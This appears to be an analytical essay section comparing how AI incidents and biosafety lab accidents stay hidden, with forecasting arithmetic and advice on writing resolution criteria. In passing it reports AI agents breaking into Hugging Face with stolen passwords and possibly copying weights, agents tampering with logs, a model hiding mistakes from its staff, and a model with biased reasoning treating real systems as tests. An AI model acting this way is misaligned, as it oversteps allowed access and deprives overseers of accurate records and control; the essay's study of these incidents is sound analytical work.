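Investigators or the organisations themselves later revised important parts of all five accounts. The CDC's count of people at risk from the anthrax changed several times, the date of the bird flu contamination moved from March to January, and the number of laboratories known to have received Dugway's anthrax rose from 86 to 194. Texas A&M's own files described an exposed worker whom its interim president had left out of his count.

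Anthropic's September account was harsher on its models than the July one, but one detail became less alarming. In July the company said that 15 real systems, one of them belonging to a security company, had run the harmful software Claude published. By September, Anthropic believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors that were installing new packages in isolated environments to inspect them.

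The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had found hundreds of attackers, when people had previously assumed one or two. OpenAI's July announcement had named two models, which was not necessarily wrong, because a company can run many agents on the same model. A forecasting question about the number of "AI systems" involved could have resolved either way.

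### Events outside the definition

Narrow reporting rules contributed to the delay in some of these cases but not others. They help explain the CDC flu team's silence, and perhaps Texas A&M's silence about Q fever, but not about brucellosis. California's AI law probably did not cover Anthropic's incidents. By contrast, the CDC's anthrax laboratory reported its accident immediately, and better definitions of reportable incidents would not have helped the laboratories that received spores from Dugway, because they didn't know the spores were live.

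Even in the bird flu case, the definition is only part of the explanation. Biosafety experts told Reuters that federal law required the CDC to report the contamination in May, when its staff learned of it. If the experts were right, the rule covered the event and the staff misread it.

A broader definition of an incident would bring in more near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", whereas most of California's categories require actual harm. METR's August post describes two events that the broader definition might capture. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR called both near misses and published them voluntarily, but the theft became public 153 to 183 days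 after it happened.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

A microbe that leaves a laboratory can make people ill, and its genes can show where it came from. According to the CDC, the poultry researchers who received its contaminated flu sample found that the H5N1 in it resembled a published sequence from Vietnam. They could identify the virus and its likely origin without seeing any CDC records.

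An AI break-in also leaves traces with the victim. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to the news site The Decoder. But when Hugging Face first published a notice about the break-in, it could not identify the developer. If a model uses stolen passwords and ordinary hacking techniques, the victim may reasonably assume a human criminal was responsible. Some incidents leave no traces outside the AI company, such as when a model hides a mistake from the staff who gave it a task.

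This difference makes AI incidents more likely to stay hidden, or to become public without anyone knowing which company was involved. It matters less for minor accidents, because those often leave no outside evidence in biology either. For example, nobody handling Dugway's spores was diagnosed with anthrax in more than a decade. It also matters less for an AI incident that does enormous damage, because many people would be trying to trace it.

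### Records that investigators can search again

AI developers keep much better records than the laboratories. The CDC's investigators had no notebook to consult about the flu contamination. Anthropic had transcripts of every run in its four incidents, each of which involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic could even repeat parts of the incidents under different conditions, which the CDC could not do with its scientist's actions on 17 January. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received from its software tools, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This was one reason Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased.

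Biological laboratories can retest samples stored in their freezers, which is partly equivalent to an AI developer searching its old transcripts. Dugway could retest old batches, but it no longer had most of them, and the spores in the rest might have changed in storage. Transcripts don't change with age, and a developer can search all the ones it has kept whenever it gets a better monitoring tool.

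Good records make an AI incident less likely to stay hidden from the developer permanently, but they do little to speed up detection if nobody searches them, as Anthropic's January break-in showed. Records can also be misleading if agents alter them, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. The public benefits only if the developer publishes what it finds.

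### Public laboratories and private companies

The records law that was used to expose Texas A&M doesn't apply to private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Even members of Congress may have to rely on a company's cooperation. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its incidents, Representative Greg Casar pressed the company on its rules for when staff must report an incident to leaders and to the government. He also complained that Anthropic had not said in its 24 August reply whether it would commit to guardrails guaranteeing that the incidents would not recur.

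AI developers can voluntarily give outsiders access. In October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. That could reveal far more than a records request, which usually produces only existing documents, possibly redacted. But a developer with something to hide can refuse to give such access, whereas state universities are subject to records laws whether they agree or not.

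Companies can also publish more than they have to. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and says it publishes risk reports every three to six months. The public knows more about that incident than about any of the 273 releases in the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 total.

Private ownership makes AI incidents more likely to stay hidden, because private companies are not subject to the public records requests that have exposed laboratory accidents against institutions' wishes. The effect is probably small over a single year, since none of the accidents revealed by those requests became public within a year of happening. Even if AI companies were subject to records requests, they would rarely help a forecaster with a question about 2026.

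### Incentives, numbers and speed

An AI company that admits an accident may lose customers or investors, or face stricter regulation. Laboratories have similar worries about grants and reputation, but a leading AI developer has much more money at stake. This probably makes AI incidents more likely to stay hidden, though there is little evidence for it. Anthropic did disclose break-ins that it could probably have kept quiet, but only after OpenAI had drawn most of the attention, when admitting a similar problem was presumably less damaging.

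Public laboratories and companies both face pressure to work fast. The CDC's flu division was preparing for a February 2014 World Health Organization meeting, for which it typically supplies 50% to 75% of the data, and staff described a heavy workload at the time of the contamination. Anthropic had a comparable problem in spring 2026, when it was producing training environments (the simulated tasks on which models learn) faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

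A small industry such as AI may be slow to discover the first incident of a given type but quick to find others like it. Nearly 200 laboratories had Dugway's anthrax, and any of them could have exposed the fault by testing it. Usually only one organisation holds a developer's transcripts, which means far fewer people could discover an incident. But the leading developers watch each other closely. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, while the discovery of live anthrax in a 2007 Dugway shipment led to no general search for eight years.

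AI also changes faster than laboratory methods do. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal this behaviour because it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. New models will presumably encounter other untested situations, which makes incidents more likely to go unnoticed at first. But monitoring can improve quickly too. Within months, Anthropic had tools that reliably blocked this kind of behaviour in tests, whereas Dugway relied on an inadequate test for a decade.

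### Published versions of the analogy

People compared AI with hazardous biology long before these incidents. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites 2015 research by Grace on parallels with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. In both fields, experts worried about fairly novel risks from a new technology and found them hard to reason about. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) suggested that machine learning researchers could learn from biosafety's written procedures, training, safety officers and graded levels of protection. In 2023 Anthropic adopted AI Safety Levels, which were loosely modelled on biosafety levels and called for stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous.

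The 2019 paper also warned that a field can have safety norms without widely following them, and that the norms may not do more good than harm. The accidents in this history support that warning. The CDC helped run the select agent programme, yet two of its own laboratories mishandled select agents in the first half of 2014.

Graded levels are also harder to apply to AI. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it has ordered and can prepare the right room before it arrives. A developer has to test a new model to find out how dangerous it is, and the July incidents happened during such tests. The developer also can't easily use something safer. After the anthrax accident, Frieden said that the CDC should not have used anthrax for the experiment at all, according to CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review*. But a developer can't substitute a weaker model when the test is meant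 to measure the stronger one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that uses reporting systems in nuclear power and aviation as models for learning from AI accidents and near misses. It calls the literature on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" that AI can build on proven frameworks. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses that would build on schemes such as the Federal Select Agent Program. But that registry would cover AI used in biology, and would not obviously include a model breaking into a company's servers.

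None of these works compares how long accidents stay hidden in the two fields. This section's comparison, and its judgements about which differences matter, are therefore inferences from a few cases, with no published study to support them. The judgement about private ownership is the most secure, because it follows from the scope of records laws. Those about commercial incentives and the number of companies are much more speculative.

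## Adjusting forecasts for incidents that stay hidden

Rough judgements about which incidents stay hidden can still improve a forecast if the forecaster estimates the chance of an incident separately from the chance that the public hears about it in time. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the inputs is harder because forecasters can only measure delays for incidents that eventually became public.

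### The event and the evidence

Let p be the probability that an incident happens during the period a question covers. Let q be the probability that, if it happens, enough evidence is public by the deadline to resolve the question yes. Leaving aside false reports, the question resolves yes with probability p × q.

It helps to estimate q in parts:

- **Detection:** the chance that the developer, a victim or anyone else ever recognises the incident
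- **Disclosure:** the chance that a recognised incident ever becomes public
- **Timeliness:** the chance that an incident that becomes public does so by the deadline

Suppose these are 0.8, 0.625 and 0.8. Their product, q, is 0.4, so if p is 30%, the question resolves yes 12% of the time. These values are illustrative, and no data set could supply the real value for detection.

Some traders already reason this way. In Manifold's market on stolen model weights, *Will a major AI lab announce*, one apparently automated trader counted a "triple hurdle": attackers must get in, they must take the weights specifically, and the company must announce the theft. The trader put the chance at about 25% when the market price was about 54%. Another comment mentions a 2023 breach at OpenAI that became public in 2024. That breach did not involve weights, but a similar delay could easily push the announcement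 of a theft past the market's deadline.

Forecasters can also discount for secrecy twice by mistake. If someone gets 30% by counting how often such incidents made the news in past years, that figure already leaves out the hidden ones. It is an estimate of p × q, and multiplying it by q again would make the forecast much too low.

### What silence shows

Imagine 100 years like the one in the example. An incident happens in 30 of them and becomes public in time in 12, which leaves 18 years with a hidden incident and 70 with none. A forecaster who has seen no report by the deadline is in one of those 88 years, and the chance that an incident happened anyway is 18 in 88, or about 20%. In general:

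probability of an incident, given no report = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The absence of reports has lowered the estimate from 30% to 20%, which is still well above zero. The size of the drop depends heavily on q.

| q | Chance the question resolves yes | Chance an incident happened, given no report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 28.5% | 2% |

People often make forecasts without adjusting for hidden incidents. A prediction for 2025 on Manifold includes the claim that no AI safety incident has ever occurred in the real world, followed in brackets by "at least none that has been publicly reported", and the evidence supports only the bracketed version.

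If no incident has been reported by 31 December, a forecaster should also lower the probability of an incident in January more than the probability of one in mid-December. A January incident would have had eleven months to become public, while a mid-December one would have had only two weeks.

### What delay costs a one-year question

If incidents happen evenly through the year and each takes L days to become public, the share that is public by year's end is 1 − L/365. The formula leaves out incidents that never become public. The share would be 96% with the 14-day disclosure lag of the CDC's anthrax accident and 52% with the 175-day lag of its bird flu accident.

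Waiting another six months before resolving the question can capture many of the remaining incidents. The table applies disclosure lags from known cases to a question about one calendar year, using the midpoint of the possible range where the exact date is unknown.

| Lag taken from | Disclosure lag | Visible by 31 December | Visible by the next 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC anthrax extracts | 14 days | 96% | 100% |
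| CDC bird flu | 175 days | 52% | 100% |
| Anthropic's January break-in | about 236 days | 35% | 85% |
| Earliest of OpenAI's six cases | about 335 days | 8% | 58% |
| Texas A&M brucellosis | about 425 days | 0% | 33% |
| Mount Sinai ferret bite | more than 11 years | 0% | 0% |

Lags vary, and their average can be misleading. If half of incidents took 14 days to come to light and half took five years, the average lag would be about two and a half years, but 48% of a year's incidents would be visible by the end of that year.

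As companies run more AI agents, more incidents may also happen late in the year, when there is less time to discover them. If the rate rose steadily from zero in January, a 175-day lag would leave only 27% of the year's incidents visible by 31 December, compared with 52% if the rate were constant.

A later reading date improves only timeliness. In the original example, a timeliness of 0.8 corresponds to a lag of 73 days. Waiting six months would raise timeliness to 1, which would raise q from 0.4 to 0.5 and the chance of a yes from 12% to 15%. Half of all incidents would still never become public.

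### Why known lags run short

Among the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 with usable dates, the three that began in July 2026 became public within 83 days, and the three older ones took between 91 and 350 days. Disclosure may have become faster, but all six incidents were public by 9 October, so a July incident that took more than 100 days to become public would be missing from the list.

Recent infections look rarer than they are because many reports have not yet arrived, and reporting delays look shorter than they are because recent data includes only the quick reports. Epidemiologists call this problem right truncation. The simplest remedy, according to *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, is to drop the last few dates or mark them as unreliable.

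A better remedy is nowcasting, which estimates how many recent events will eventually be reported. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a table of case counts, with a row for each date and a column for each length of delay. The older rows are complete, but the recent ones have gaps because some reports haven't arrived. The method uses the older rows to estimate what share of cases is normally reported within each delay. If four cases have been reported for the latest date, and 40% are normally reported this quickly, the expected total is 4 / 0.4 = 10.

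Insurers have the same problem with hacking. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, point out that a company's breach can take five to ten years to be reported, so databases seem to show attacks declining in recent years. When they corrected for the delays, the decline became an increase. They estimated that organisations discover only 8% to 18% of incidents right away.

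Such corrections are far from exact. Sangari and Dallal tested theirs against reports that arrived a year later, and its estimates were too low for recent months in one test and generally too high in the other. Delays longer than any yet observed are also hard to correct for, which matters for a field as young as AI.

Reporting delays for data breaches have grown over time, but the standard method assumes they stay the same. In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), Avanzi, Tan and colleagues studied breaches that companies had to report to eight US states. The share reported in the same quarter as the breach fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. For breaches affecting more than 500 Californians, the average delay grew from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 in late 2021. Sometimes up to a quarter of a period's breaches were reported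 in the fourth and fifth quarters, so Avanzi and colleagues warn insurers not to be reassured by a low number of early reports.

Too few AI incidents are known to fill in a reporting triangle, but a forecaster can still apply the same logic. This means giving more weight to the reporting lags of older incidents, since a recent incident can be known only if its lag was short, and assuming that the true lags are somewhat longer than the known ones.

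### Incidents that never come out

Nowcasting estimates only the incidents that will eventually be reported. Suppose there are ten incidents, of which five will ever become public and four are public by the end of the year. Dividing four by the timeliness of 0.8 correctly gives the five that will become public, but it leaves out the five that will stay hidden.

*Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) covers even less, because it excludes breaches that took more than a year to report. That may be reasonable for modelling routine delays, but applying the same rule to the laboratory accidents that journalists and campaigners found through records requests, such as the ferret bite at Mount Sinai, would remove nearly all the cases of interest.

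Capture–recapture is a method for estimating cases that no source recorded. It compares two lists and looks at how much they overlap. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

Suppose companies announce 12 AI incidents, newspapers report 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the lists contain 16 different incidents, so about four are missing from both.

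The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. This assumption would clearly fail for AI incidents, because newspapers learn of many of them from the companies. If that raised the overlap from six to nine, the estimate would fall to about 13, the number of different incidents on the two lists. That would imply that no incidents were hidden, when the newspapers had mostly repeated the companies' announcements.

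Dependence can also cause an overestimate. If reporters concentrated on incidents that companies had not announced, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would rise. But dependence that causes an underestimate seems more common in the known cases. Even the Philadelphia police spoke about Claude's false tip only after Anthropic told them about it.

More lists would help somewhat. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, since it's impossible to tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other. But company statements, news stories and public incident databases could all draw on the same announcements, so a third list might add little.

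The method also assumes that every case has the same chance of appearing on a list, but an incident that nobody has recognised can't appear on any. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which concerns deaths at work in Norway, quotes a warning that neither this assumption nor independence "can be directly tested". An analyst also has to match incidents across the lists, which an anonymised government total makes impossible.

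### Severity changes q

Minor incidents are the easiest to miss. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* notes that milder cases of whooping cough are less likely to be tested and reported. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that databases are especially incomplete for small breaches, while extreme ones tend to be "difficult to suppress". It gives the example of Uber, which concealed a breach affecting 57 million people that later became public.

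However, a severe incident may not come out quickly. Avanzi and colleagues found that larger data breaches took longer to report than smaller ones. Stolen data may cause no visible harm for months, however many people are affected. An explosion or a wave of deaths would be noticed at once, but the public might still not know by the deadline that an AI system had caused it.

Using a q estimated from minor biological accidents for a catastrophe would therefore be a mistake. Laboratories may have reported as few as 5% of releases from 2003 through 2006, on a very rough estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance of happening this year. With q at 0.05, a year without reports of one would lower the probability that it happened only to 1.9%, as if a catastrophe could easily go unnoticed. With a more plausible q of 0.95, the probability would fall to 0.1%.

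The rate of minor accidents is no better a source for p. American laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, but to turn that number into a rate of catastrophes, a forecaster would need to know how often a minor release becomes a catastrophic one, and the 2024 figures don't include that.

Forecasters usually estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, and their answers vary widely with the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* put the chance of such an incident by 2030 at 71%. That market counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths would qualify, which is presumably a much smaller incident than the experts had in mind.

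### Writing questions that allow for late evidence

Question writers can prevent some of these problems by setting separate deadlines for the incident and the evidence. A question might cover incidents that begin in 2026 and accept evidence published by 30 June 2027. Forecasting could still close on 31 December 2026, so nobody could use later news to improve their forecast. The main drawback is that forecasters wait six months longer for their scores.

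Metaculus already allows a later reading date. The resolution date that a writer enters on the site is often a guess and is not binding, so the later date should go in the resolution criteria. Metaculus's general guidance also describes questions, such as those on elections, that resolve on early results and specify that the resolution will change if the final results differ. A question about AI incidents could likewise have a provisional answer in January and a final one in July.

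Questions about the "first" incident of some kind need extra care, because an earlier one may be discovered later. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had done so before the question opened, but the question's writer didn't know, and the question resolved as ambiguous.

The criteria should also specify how to treat an anonymised total. California's first count of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, one day too late for a question that accepts evidence only until the end of 2026. For questions with a later deadline, a sensible rule is to count a total only if the published category is enough to show that the criteria were met. A listed loss of control that injured someone could resolve a question about any injury from an AI system, but not one about $100 million in damage or about a particular company.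 A total of zero should not by itself resolve a question as "no" if the state's definition is narrower than the question's.

Some forecasting questions are meant to be about what becomes public, and their titles should make that clear. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* does this well, so nobody should mistake its price for the probability that Russia has stolen a model.

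### Two questions put to the test

Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, the market with the $100 million threshold, stood at 25% on 9 May 2026. The incident must both happen in 2026 and be "publicly documented by December 31, 2026", so an incident in December would have at most a month to become public.

The deadline is short for the sources the market accepts, which include court documents, regulatory filings and financial disclosures. A company that lost $100 million in November might well not state the amount until its annual accounts the following year. The loss would probably be hard to hide, but it could take months to establish its size and show that an AI system had directly caused it. A price of 25% would imply about a 31% chance of such an incident if q were 0.8, and a 50% chance if q were 0.5.

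A better version would be: "Resolves yes if an AI loss-of-control incident that began in 2026 directly caused more than $100 million in damage by 31 December 2026, according to evidence published by 30 June 2027." The existing definitions and list of sources could stay, with the rule on anonymised totals added. The question needs a later deadline for evidence as well as a date for the incident. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* dates the incident, but it ignores evidence not submitted by the time the market closes, which is also 31 December.

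The second test is the Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, about whether the swarm of OpenAI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident copied any of OpenAI's own model weights outside the company. In September, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. That figure combines the chance that the agents took weights with the chance that someone would establish this in time. If forecasters thought a real theft had a 40% chance of being confirmed by the deadline, their 7% would imply a 17.5% chance that the agents had taken weights, or 10% if they thought confirmation was 70% likely.

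The later deadline was useful here because the early accounts were incomplete. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) point out that the public learned only in August how much worse things were than the first announcements had implied. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) covered the results of two new investigations 39 days after OpenAI's announcement, too late for a question that closed at the end of July.

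The word "confirmed" in the title is ambiguous, so the criteria should specify whether OpenAI must admit the theft or an outside investigator's finding would be enough. They should also distinguish a finding that no weights left the company from the lack of any finding. Both would lead to "No", but only the first would be strong evidence that the weights were safe.
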